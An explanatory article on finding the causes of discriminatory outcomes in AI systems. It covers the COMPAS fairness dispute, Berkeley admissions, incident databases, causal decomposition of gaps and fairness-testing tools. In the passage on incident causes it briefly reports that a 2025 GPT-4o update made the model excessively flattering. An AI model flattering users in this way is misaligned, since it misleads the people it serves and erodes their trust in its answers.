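# Finding the causes of discriminatory outcomes in AI systems

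## Why is finding a biased outcome only a first step?

Causal analysis of algorithmic bias is the study of why an AI system's outputs differ between groups of people. Auditors and journalists have documented many such differences, in risk scores for defendants, hiring tools, face recognition and medical software. They mostly compare a system's results by race or sex and publish the gap. But gaps of the same size can have different causes. The developers may have trained the system on records that under-represent one group, or trained it to predict the wrong thing. Somebody may have set a threshold badly after training. Or the groups may differ in their circumstances, and the system may have reproduced that difference accurately. The cause determines which repairs could work. For example, collecting more data on an under-represented group does little good if the developers chose the wrong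 thing to predict.

### Features, labels and groups

Most of these systems are predictive models. Their developers start with records of past cases. Each record contains features, the information the model takes in (age, number of earlier arrests, years of schooling), and a label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict (a new arrest, an unpaid loan). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then apply the model to new people, whose outcomes are not yet known. The model learns only from the records of past cases, so it also learns whatever is wrong with them.

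A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Even when it is left out of a model's features, other features can carry much of the same information. A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for another. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode is a proxy for race. Labels can also be proxies, as when arrests are used to measure crime, or the cost of a patient's care is used to measure how ill the patient is.

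A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, whatever its cause. Discrimination is a disparity, or part of one, that people judge wrongful or unlawful because of how it arises. News reports often use the two words interchangeably. A model that sends more 70-year-olds than 30-year-olds for heart checks produces a large disparity by age, but few people would call it discrimination. Measurement alone can establish a disparity, but establishing discrimination also requires explaining how the disparity came about and judging whether that makes it wrongful or unlawful.

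### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over what counts as a biased system concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in several US states use to estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, derives the score from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from records. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, examined the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the formula had wrongly flagged black people at almost twice the rate of white people.

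ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts, which are enough to calculate every measure in the argument. It treats any score above "low" (5 or more out of 10) as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
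| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Demographic parity requires a system to give the adverse rating to the same share of each group. COMPAS fails this test because it gives that rating to 59% of one group and 35% of another. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) sets this measure aside for predicting reoffending because it is hard to justify there, but accepts that it suits hiring or admissions.

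Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. ProPublica in effect applied this standard, which COMPAS also fails.

Calibration requires a given score to mean the same thing in each group. For example, black and white defendants who score 7 should go on to reoffend at the same rate. Predictive parity, shown in the last row of the table, is a coarser test that compares reoffending rates only among all defendants above the cut-off. COMPAS comes close to meeting both, and Northpointe based its defence on predictive parity. ProPublica replied that this is the view of the customer, the judge, who wants to know how far to trust a high score. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk.

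Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova showed why with one equation. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), PPV for the share of higher-risk people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then, for any group and any cut-off:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. If COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% for both black and white defendants, the figures for all defendants together, its false positive rates would still differ. They would be about 42% for black defendants, whose base rate is 51%, and 26% for white defendants, whose base rate is 39%.

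*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a proof that does not depend on a cut-off. It assumes strict calibration, meaning that in each group, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The scores in a group then add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so the average score equals the group's base rate, p, which is the share who reoffend. The proof also assumes that non-reoffenders have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that reoffenders have the same average score, y. Each group's average score is then x(1 − p) + yp, which must equal p. For fixed x and y, only one value of p solves this equation, unless x is 0 and y is 1, in which case the score never errs. An imperfect score can therefore meet all these conditions only when the groups have equal base rates.

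Neither result explains why the base rates differ, because the 51% and 39% are inputs to the equations. The difference could come from conduct, poverty, how heavily police patrol a district, or a mixture of these, and the table would look the same in each case. A fairness measure summarises the joint pattern of group, score and outcome, so choosing a better measure would not explain what caused that pattern.

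ProPublica went beyond comparing rates by running a regression, a statistical model that estimates how one variable relates to another while holding chosen variables fixed. With criminal history, later reoffending, age and sex held fixed, black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score. This rules out some simple explanations but does not identify a mechanism. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so nobody outside the company could see "what might be driving the disparity", as ProPublica put it. The company did disclose that the factors included education and employment. Either could act as a proxy for race, as could many of the other questions.

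*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the newsroom had applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly in the data, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore too high, but the false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Berkeley's admissions and the causal graph

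The standard example of a disparity that looks different on closer inspection comes from university admissions and involves no computer model. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study in 101 departments. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

However, each department made its own admissions decisions. DePaul University's teaching page *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* lists the figures for the six largest departments, taken from a statistics textbook. The page misprints the number of male applicants to department A as 835 instead of 825.

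| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

These six departments admitted about 44% of men and 30% of women overall. Yet four of them admitted women at a higher rate than men, and in the other two men's rate was only 3 or 4 percentage points higher. The overall gap arose because just over half of the men applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a difference in the total shrinks or changes sign within all or nearly all of the subgroups. Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed the case in 1975 and concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of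 discrimination.

Whether to believe the totals or the department figures is a question about causes. Such questions can be posed with a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow represents an assumption that one variable affects another. The usual graph for Berkeley has three arrows. One runs from sex to department, because men and women chose different fields. Another runs from department to admission, because departments differed in how many of their applicants they admitted. The third runs directly from sex to admission and represents the bias the investigators were looking for, in which committees treated an applicant differently because she was a woman.

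Department is a mediator in this graph, meaning a variable through which one variable affects another. Comparing men and women within a department blocks the path through it. If no other factors are involved, any remaining difference must be the effect shown by the direct arrow. Statisticians can also divide the overall gap into the part that runs through department choice and the part that does not, but they must first choose a graph.

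The conclusion depends on the condition "if nothing else is going on." The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that some unrecorded trait might affect both the department people chose and their chance of getting in. His example was state of residence, and another would be technical preparation for a particular field. Such a variable is a confounder, meaning that it affects two others and so makes them vary together. When a confounder affects both department choice and admission, comparing applicants within a department is no longer fair.

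Equal admission rates can hide unequal treatment, as a hypothetical department shows. A hundred men apply, half with strong preparation and half with ordinary preparation. The committee admits 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the ordinary ones, so 50 men get in. The department has a reputation for being unwelcoming to women, so only strongly prepared women apply. A hundred do, and the committee admits 50. The admission rates for men and women are identical, but a strongly prepared woman had a 50% chance of admission, compared with 80% for a strongly prepared man. A table of sex, department and decision would not show this difference, because it doesn't include preparation.

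In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) worked out what one can still conclude if a hidden confounder of this kind is allowed. If sex has no direct effect on admission, it can affect the outcome only by changing which departments people apply to. This limits the sum of two figures for each department. The first is the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, or the same share for women, whichever is larger. The second is calculated the same way for applicants who were rejected there. Without a direct effect, these two figures cannot add up to more than 1. The team drew a million samples from the range of distributions that the Berkeley figures make plausible, and none exceeded the limit.

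Staying within the limit does not clear the committees, because such data are equally compatible with graphs that have a direct arrow and a graph that has none. Bhadane and colleagues therefore call fairness in this case "undecidable". The figures also suggest that, with applicants spread over six departments, no set of decisions could have failed this test. Even if department C had admitted every man who applied and turned away every woman, the two retained shares would have added up to about 0.44, well within the limit. The paper also gives a formula for the range in which the direct effect of sex must lie for each department. For department A, the range runs from a disadvantage for women of about 84 percentage points to an advantage of about 80. To reach a verdict, an investigator would need information or assumptions from outside the table, such as records of applicants' qualifications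 or an argued limit on how strong the hidden trait could be.

Another objection would stand even if the committees had been perfectly even-handed. Bickel and colleagues themselves wrote that women's "socialization and education" steered them toward crowded and less well funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that the outcome can be regarded as unfair because of what lies behind the choice of department, and that whether to do so is a value judgement. Two people who agree on every arrow in the causal graph can therefore disagree about whether the outcome is fair. Someone asking whether the committees broke a rule will treat department choice as an innocent explanation, while someone asking whether women had an equal chance of a doctorate may well see it as the injustice itself.

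### From a list of incidents to a list of causes

Berkeley's investigators at least had every application on file. Most reports of harm from AI reach the public as news stories, and several organisations collect these in databases. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, a study from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, read through two of the collections to find cases that bear on diversity and inclusion. They used the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC, and sorted the entries with a decision tree of four questions:

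1. Did the incident affect any human being, directly or indirectly? If it did not, it is unrelated to diversity and inclusion.
2. Does the entry mention a diversity attribute, such as sex, race, age, disability, accent or income? If so, it is related.
3. If it mentions none, does it involve bias, unfairness or discrimination? If so, the classifier needs more information.
4. If it does not, is there an implicit attribute, such as victims of one age group or names that suggest a religion? If so, the classifier again needs more information; if not, the incident is unrelated.

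The team judged 189 of 551 incidents (34%) in the AI Incident Database to be related to discrimination, and 144 of the 310 (46%) it read in AIAAIC. Race was the most frequent attribute in both databases. The combined share is 39%, a little below the "almost half" in the paper's abstract. Another 80 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 50 in AIAAIC had too little information to classify.

Classifying the incidents took judgement. When a second researcher independently classified the first 100, the two researchers disagreed on 26 and settled these by discussion. The lead author later changed another 45 decisions after rereading the whole set, and 17 more after discussions with outside practitioners.

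The four questions don't identify what went wrong inside a system. An entry that mentions race counts as related whether the cause was the training data, a careless threshold or a journalist's misreading. The team's example of an unrelated case is a study of 8,061 reports of malfunctions in robotic surgery, including 144 deaths. The entry doesn't say who the patients were, so a disparity among them would go unnoticed. The team could not decide some cases, including an algorithm that rated New York schoolteachers. The disputes over it might reflect skewed data or overlooked factors such as class size, or teachers might simply have disliked their ratings. Shams and colleagues write that the tree offers only "preliminary insights" unless a thorough causal analysis follows.

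### Why outsiders rarely know the cause

Researchers have tried to infer the causes of AI failures from public reports. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) acknowledge that the exact causes are "seldom known by outsiders". Annotators using their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy first record the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which news reports nearly always reveal. They then infer the likely method from expert knowledge and from the technology used in earlier incidents with the same goal. From the goal and method, they infer technical causes, such as a skewed data distribution or real-world conditions that have changed since training. They link each entry to the passage that supports it and label it "known" or "potential".

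The two researchers had applied the scheme to 41 incidents, about an eighth of the database at the time. They assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each incident and marked 51% of all annotations, including those for goals and methods, as only "potential". Goals are nearly always known, so the share of doubtful entries is probably higher among the causes alone. The suspected causes, many of them unconfirmed, are hypotheses that nobody can test without access to the system. There is also some risk of circularity, because a wrong guess about one incident becomes part of the evidence for the next.

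The number of recorded incidents has grown much faster than knowledge of their causes. By March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). That is about two and a half times the number that the CSIRO team had read. The database has fields for causes, but they are optional, and most entries contain only basic facts such as title, date, deployer and harmed parties. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that incident databases do not systematically record the information an investigator would need. For AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, the paper lists activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used.

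Companies hold most of this material and have reason to keep it to themselves. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database and co-wrote the taxonomy, explains in a June 2026 post, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, that a candid written account of what caused a harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find, so the firms best able to explain failures are also the most reluctant to document them. Even those with access may not find the cause. Ezell and colleagues note that when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could suggest only that several changes, each beneficial on its own, had combined badly.

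Regulators have begun to ask for causes. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Under Commitment 9, a company that reports a serious incident to the authorities must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The initial report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company must then send updates every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Ezell and colleagues, writing about the third draft of the code, complained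 that the EU had not described how to carry out a root cause analysis or what information to base it on.

A single-purpose score like COMPAS would fall outside this chapter. A separate provision of the AI Act, Article 73, covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which are reported to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on draft guidance for that article. McGregor expects limited help from such laws for now because the European rules and California's equivalent cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and the infrastructure to collect, analyse and share the reports at scale does not yet exist.

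## How can a disparity be divided among its causes?

Statisticians have a fairly settled procedure for finding the root causes of a disparity between groups. They treat the disparity as a sum and work out how much each path in a causal graph contributes. The analyst first specifies which two groups to compare, which outcome to study, and whether to explain a system's decisions or the real-world results it tries to predict. The analyst then draws the graph, with an arrow for each assumed influence, and checks whether the available data could answer the question if the graph were correct. If so, the analyst estimates the effect along each path. Finally, somebody has to make a legal and moral judgement about which paths are permissible.

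### Splitting a gap in job offers

An invented employer makes offers to 52% of applicants from group A and 31% of applicants from group B, a gap of 21 percentage points. Its records show where each applicant lives and whether they hold a professional certificate, which 60% of group A and 40% of group B do. In most of the country, 70% of group A's certificate holders and 30% of its other applicants get offers. For group B, the rates are 10 points lower, at 60% and 20%. In one region, all these rates are 10 points lower than in the rest of the country. 20% of group A and 50% of group B live in that region, and within each group, certificates are equally common inside and outside it.

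The graph has an arrow from group to offer, which represents any difference in how the employer treats similar applicants. Arrows also run from group to certificate and from certificate to offer, so the certificate is a mediator. Region has an arrow to offer too, but belonging to group B does not make anyone move to the region. The two groups live in different places because of older history, so region is a confounder.

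To divide the gap, start with group B's applicants as they are and replace one thing at a time with its group A equivalent:

| Employer's treatment | Certificates | Regions | Calculation | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As for B | As in B | As in B | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 | 31% |
| As for A | As in B | As in B | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 | 41% |
| As for A | As in A | As in B | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 | 49% |
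| As for A | As in A | As in A | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 | 52% |

The rate rises by 10 points, then 8, then 3. Each step corresponds to a formally defined counterfactual effect, which compares what happens with what would have happened if one thing had been different.

- The counterfactual direct effect is the offer rate that group B's applicants would have if the employer treated them as members of A but they kept their own certificates, minus the rate they actually have: 41 − 31 = 10.
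- The counterfactual indirect effect is that same 41%, minus the rate they would have if their certificates also changed to what they would have been in group A: 41 − 49 = −8.
- The counterfactual spurious effect is that 49%, minus group A's actual rate: 49 − 52 = −3. The employer's treatment and the certificates are now the same on both sides, so only the difference in regions remains.

Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim published the general result in 2018 as the causal explanation formula:

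gap = direct effect − indirect effect − spurious effect

Here that is 10 − (−8) − (−3) = 21. The formula subtracts the last two effects because Zhang and Bareinboim measure them in the reverse direction, from A's circumstances back to B's. It is easier to change those signs first and read each part as a contribution to the gap. In this example the contributions are 10, 8 and 3, which add up to 21. A positive contribution widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

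The division helps the employer because each part has its own remedy. Treating similar applicants alike would close 10 points of the gap. Equal access to certificates would close 8, and dropping the regional penalty would close 3.

The example is unusually simple in that applicants lose 10 points for being in group B, with or without the certificate. Suppose instead that certificate holders lose 15 points and other applicants lose 5. The gap is then 20 points. Changing the employer's treatment first gives a direct part of 9 and an indirect part of 8, but changing the certificates first gives 11 and 6. The explanation formula fixes an order, so its parts always add up to the gap. Another order would be about as easy to defend, so small differences between the parts don't deserve much weight.

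### When the data can answer the question

The first and last rows of the table are observed offer rates. The two middle rows describe situations that never occurred, such as group B's applicants receiving group A's treatment. Whether an analyst can calculate such rates from ordinary records is the problem of identification. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, gives a general formula for it, which for this example becomes:

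rate(i, j, k) = sum over all w and z of P(offer | group i, w, z) × P(w | group j, z) × P(z | group k)

Here w is certificate status and z is region. The letter i sets which group's treatment to use, j sets which group's certificates, and k sets which group's regions, and each can be chosen separately. The second row of the table is rate(A, B, B). Everything on the right-hand side is a proportion that the employer can calculate by counting.

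The formula holds only under conditions that the records cannot fully confirm. No unrecorded factor may influence two of the variables, except through links already in the graph. Every combination of certificate and region must also include people from both groups, so that the groups can be compared. If there is an unrecorded common cause, the formula still gives three numbers that add up to 21, but they will usually be wrong.

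Real datasets have too many variables for a table like this one, so analysts fit statistical models to estimate the proportions. They often repeat the calculation on resampled data to get a margin of error. Some use "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of group membership and remain accurate if either model is correct.

### Three real gaps

The rates at issue in the COMPAS dispute could not show where the racial gap came from. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) applied the explanation formula to ProPublica's data, comparing white with non-white defendants. Its graph treats age and sex as confounders. The mediators are juvenile offences, earlier offences and the degree of the charge, all of which race may affect through bias in policing and criminal justice. The paper divided both the gap in actual reoffending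 within two years and the gap in COMPAS's predictions of it. The contributions below are in percentage points, and a positive figure means a higher rate for non-white defendants.

| Path | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Indirect, through criminal record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.5 |

The predicted gap is about twice the real one, and most of the excess is in the direct part. Race had no detectable direct effect on reoffending (the margin of error was 2.6 points), but it had a direct effect of 6 points on the predictions, with a margin of 3. This breakdown is more informative than a comparison of error rates because it helps narrow down where to look. But it does not show that Northpointe used race, because "direct" means only that the effect bypasses the variables in the graph,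 which has just five besides race. Some or all of the 6 points could run through education or employment, which Northpointe said it used but the graph leaves out.

Plecko and Bareinboim's *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) goes on to split the spurious part between age and sex. Its measure compares white defendants with all defendants instead of with non-white ones. White defendants reoffended 2.6 percentage points less often than they would have with the whole sample's mix of ages and sexes. Adjusting only the mix of men and women to match accounted for 0.4 points, and then adjusting the ages as well accounted for the other 2.2, or about 85%. Presumably the white defendants were older on average, and older people reoffend less.

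A division can also reveal something where the overall gap is close to zero. Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, studied 466,566 home-loan records from Washington State in 2016. Lenders approved non-Asian applicants only 0.5 points more often than Asian applicants, a gap that few auditors would pursue. But the direct contribution was 3.0 points against Asian applicants. Income and loan amount, the two mediators, offset 0.9 points of it, and a further 1.7 points disappeared through background differences in property type, loan type, occupancy and sex. (The rounded parts add up to 0.4.)

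The analysis had no credit scores, which lenders would normally see, so the 3-point direct part may include differences in credit history. The analysis also treated loan type as a confounder, although an applicant's race could plausibly affect which loan they apply for. The finding is therefore a stronger reason to examine the lenders' files than to accuse them of discrimination.

In the same study, census data on incomes showed the opposite pattern. White people were 10.4 percentage points more likely than others to earn over $50,000 a year, but only 1.5 points of that gap were a direct effect of race. Education, occupation and other mediators contributed 3.2 points, and differences in age, sex and marital status contributed 5.7. Treating the whole gap as direct would have overstated the direct effect about sevenfold.

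Kohankhaki and colleagues also estimated how the direct effect varied from one loan applicant to the next. They then trained their own model to predict approvals and checked its accuracy in different parts of the data. In the comparison of Asian with non-Asian applicants, the model was right 77% of the time overall, but only 67% of the time where the estimated direct effect exceeded 7 points. A company that tested its model only by race would miss this drop in accuracy.

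Plečko's 2026 paper tracks the difference in survival between Indigenous and other patients after admission to intensive care in Australia. It covers 249,958 patients admitted between January 2023 and July 2024, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. Other patients' survival advantage grew for the first three weeks after admission, then shrank, and from day 80 the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This overall gap combined large effects in opposite directions. Indigenous patients arrived with more severe acute and chronic illness, which by day 50 had lowered their survival by almost 3 percentage points, in a population where under 10% died. They also tended to be younger, which raised their survival. The direct effect favoured them too, for reasons the analysis cannot identify. Plečko cautions that living in a remote area could affect several of these variables at once. Even so,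 a hospital system that looked only at the overall gap would conclude that there was little to fix, and would overlook the difference in illness at admission, which it might be able to reduce.

### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Once the gap is in parts, someone has to decide which parts are wrong. One strict answer is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same probability had that person belonged to another group:

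P(prediction if the group were a | what is known about the person) = P(prediction if the group were a′ | what is known about the person)

To apply this definition, the analyst first uses the person's record to infer the background factors behind it, then changes the group and updates everything in the graph that depends on it, and finally makes the prediction again. For an applicant from group B, this includes working out whether they would have had a certificate as a member of group A.

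A hiring rule that ignores group and relies on the certificate therefore fails the test, because group membership affects who holds one. A rule that relies only on region passes, because group does not affect region in the graph, so region stays fixed when the group changes. Counterfactual fairness forbids the direct and indirect parts of the gap and allows the spurious part.

Checking the definition for an individual is harder than dividing a gap between groups. If group B's members had belonged to group A, their certificate rate would have risen from 40% to 60%. At least a third of those without a certificate would then have had one, but the employer's records don't show which people these are.

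Counterfactual fairness also rules out some distinctions that most people would accept. If the job involves high-voltage wiring and the certificate is an electrician's licence, few would want the employer to ignore it. Path-specific fairness allows for this. It requires the effect of group to be zero only along the paths judged unfair, and permits it along the others. In the hiring example, the same 21-point gap then contains anything from no discrimination to 21 points of it:

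| Paths judged permissible | Part of the gap judged wrongful |
|---|---|
| None | 21 points |
| Region | 18 points |
| Certificate | 13 points |
| Certificate and region | 10 points |
| All, including direct treatment | 0 points |

More data would make the figures more precise, but it would not help anybody choose a row.

### How the law divides the paths

According to Plečko and Bareinboim, two doctrines in US discrimination law correspond roughly to paths in a causal graph. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anybody intended it, and it usually occurs along indirect paths. An employer may keep such a practice if it is a business necessity, meaning that the criterion is relevant to the work. In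 a causal analysis, business necessity becomes a list of permitted paths.

Drawing up the list requires knowledge of the job and a view about justice. A court might accept that an electrician needs a licence but reject the same requirement for an office job. Even when the employer needs the licence, the outcome may be unjust if group B holds fewer licences because training colleges once turned its members away. In the COMPAS data, people will probably permit the path through a defendant's earlier offences if they regard those offences as a record of conduct, but may refuse if they think the record partly reflects where the police patrol.

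A difference is called "spurious" when group membership does not itself cause it, but such a difference can still be unfair. In redlining, for example, lenders turned down applications from certain postcodes and so harmed minority applicants through where they lived, a path that an analyst might well label spurious. The regional penalty in the hiring example has the same structure. People might excuse that penalty if the employer's site is a two-hour drive from the region, but most would not if the employer simply distrusts people from there.

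Earlier work on path-specific fairness did not specify how large an effect a permitted path may carry. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the effect should equal the one along the same path in the real outcome. Suppose differences in certificates account for a 5-point gap between the groups in who could do the job, but an 8-point gap in who gets an offer. Business necessity would cover 5 of those 8 points, but not the other 3. This limit would prevent a company from defending a criterion as relevant and then giving it far more weight than its relevance justifies. However, applying the limit requires an accurate measure of the real outcome, and employers rarely know how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

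This rule also lets people in the COMPAS dispute argue about which paths are permissible instead of choosing between demographic parity and predictive parity. If no path is permissible, the groups must receive the adverse prediction at equal rates, which is demographic parity. If every path is permissible, the predictions must reproduce all the group differences in the real outcome, which leads to predictive parity, the standard behind Northpointe's defence. Permitting only some paths gives a requirement between these two. The two standards still cannot both hold when base rates differ.

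Plečko and Bareinboim tested this by building new predictors from the COMPAS data with different lists of permitted paths. When they permitted no paths, the gap between groups was smallest and the predictors were furthest from predictive parity. When they permitted the paths through age, sex and criminal record, the reverse was true, and accuracy was higher.

They also imagined a court that permits only the differences due to age and sex. COMPAS fails that standard because its direct and indirect contributions are both clearly above zero. Its spurious contribution passes, since 3.8 points is statistically indistinguishable from the 3.2 points in actual reoffending. They conclude that the predictions violate both legal doctrines but concede that their choice of permitted paths was arbitrary. A court that accepted criminal record as a necessity would have to compare 7.7 points with 5.1 on the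 indirect path, and would still have to ask what makes up the direct 6 points.

### Searching for subgroups and factors

In all these analyses, a person decides which groups and variables to examine. A large dataset has too many combinations to try by hand, and a factor that matters in one part of it may be irrelevant in another. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) presents ExDis, a program that automates the search. The user supplies a dataset, an outcome, two groups to compare and a causal graph. The user also separates attributes that people can change, such as work experience, from those they can't, such as age and ethnicity.

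ExDis uses the unchangeable attributes to find every subgroup that covers at least 5% of the data. Within each subgroup, it searches the changeable attributes for the factor whose estimated effect on the outcome differs most between the two groups being compared. It selects up to five of these explanations, limiting how many people they have in common. It keeps only subgroups where the gap in outcomes runs in the direction being studied. The ranking depends on how differently the factor affects the two groups, so the top-ranked subgroup need not have the largest gap.

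Blau and colleagues tried ExDis on three surveys and compared its choices with those of an exhaustive search, which tries every possible set of explanations.

| Survey | People | Disparity under study | Score relative to exhaustive search | Time, ExDis / exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 47,702 | Data and business analysts earn more than back-end developers | 55% | 62 s / 181 s |
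| US census survey, seven states | 1,420,652 | Manual workers have health insurance less often | 84% | 1,170 s / 3,130 s |
| US medical survey | 13,528 | Subgroups where men are nervous more often than others, against the general trend | 100% | 17 s / 19 s |

In the census survey, 78.6% of manual workers had health insurance, compared with 91.5% of people overall. Having no personal earnings was the factor in all five explanations that ExDis produced. Among white Spanish speakers in the South, for example, it lowered manual workers' estimated chance of insurance by 7.7 points but raised the chance for all occupations combined by 4.9. This is a useful lead for researchers, but it doesn't show how much of the 13-point gap the factor explains, since few people in manual jobs are likely to have no earnings. An explanation can score highly on ExDis's measure and still account for very little of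 the disparity.

Some of the results are also doubtful. In the developer survey, the top explanation concerned white heterosexual people whose parents had attended secondary school. Among them, ExDis estimated that hoping to become a manager within five years raised analysts' pay by $154,024 and developers' pay by $31,354. The first figure is larger than the average pay of analysts in that subgroup, $129,749. An ambition is unlikely to have such an effect, and it may well be a result of someone's position and salary rather than a cause. The score relative to exhaustive search doesn't rule out such errors, because it measures how well ExDis optimises its own criterion. Nobody knows the true causes in these surveys, so the test could not show whether the explanations were correct.

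### Locating unfair decisions inside a program

ExDis looks for causes in data about people, while *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the program that makes the decisions. Its tool, Remi, takes a person's record and changes the protected attribute and anything that has to change with it. For example, when it changes a man's sex, it also changes "husband" to "wife". It runs the program on both versions and labels the pair unfair if the decisions differ. After doing this for thousands of people, it fits a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about their attributes, that separates the fair pairs from the unfair ones. The branches that end in unfair pairs become rules describing where the program discriminates.

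The team first tested Remi on six small programs whose logic it knew, so it could compare the results with the right answer. One hiring program does not use ethnicity as an input. It hires applicants from the top five colleges, and anyone else whose college rank minus years of experience is less than five. But in the simulated population, members of one ethnic group have college ranks five places worse. An applicant outside that group with 13 years' experience and a college ranked 16th has a difference of 3, so the program hires them. If the same person belonged to the group, their college would be ranked 21st and the difference would be 8, so the program would reject them.

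Remi found 2,250 such people among 30,000 simulated applicants and produced 97 rules that together covered 98% of those people. One rule picked out applicants with 12 to 15 years' experience from colleges ranked about 15th to 17th, which is exactly where five places in the ranking change the outcome. All the unfairness in this example is indirect, so a test that changed only the ethnicity field would have found none of it.

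In a program that predicts reoffending, changing a defendant's sex altered the result for 206 of 6,908 people. A single rule described all 206 as people aged 20 or under with no more than three earlier offences. Remi did worst on a program that assigns risk partly at random, where its rules covered only about 54% of the affected people.

The rules can also serve as guardrails. When a new case matches a rule, the system refers it to a person instead of deciding automatically. In four of the six programs, this left no unfair decisions and wrongly referred at most 32 cases. In the hiring program, it cut unfair decisions from 2,250 to 2, but it also referred 2,670 applicants whose result did not depend on ethnicity. In the partly random program, 1,338 of 3,286 unfair decisions remained.

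Akash and colleagues then studied 20 neural networks, whose internal logic cannot be read in this way. Twelve predicted income from census data, and eight predicted whether a bank's customers would open a term deposit. The reduction in unfair decisions depended heavily on which testing tool had supplied the unfair cases. For the income models, guardrails removed 42% to 56% of the cases found by one tool and 83% to 95% of those found by another. In the first income model, the guardrails cut unfair decisions from 7,173 to 4,111 but wrongly held back 1,323 other cases. Retraining the same model on corrected examples had raised the number of unfair decisions to 7,571.

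These results are weaker evidence about causes than the tests on the small programs. The researchers had no known logic to compare the rules with, and they acknowledge that they may not know which attributes should change along with sex or race. Without that knowledge, the test mostly detects direct effects and can miss a path like the one through college rank. The researchers also counted withheld decisions as successes when calculating the reductions, but they did not test whether the person who receives the case decides it more fairly.

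## How does skewed training data produce unequal errors?

Even if every label in its training data is correct, a model can make more errors for one group than for another because of which cases the data includes. This skew takes three main forms.

- **Too few examples.** The data hold 10,000 men and 400 women, so the model learns the patterns among women less precisely.
- **Unrepresentative examples.** The group has plenty of records, but the people in them differ from those the model will later assess.
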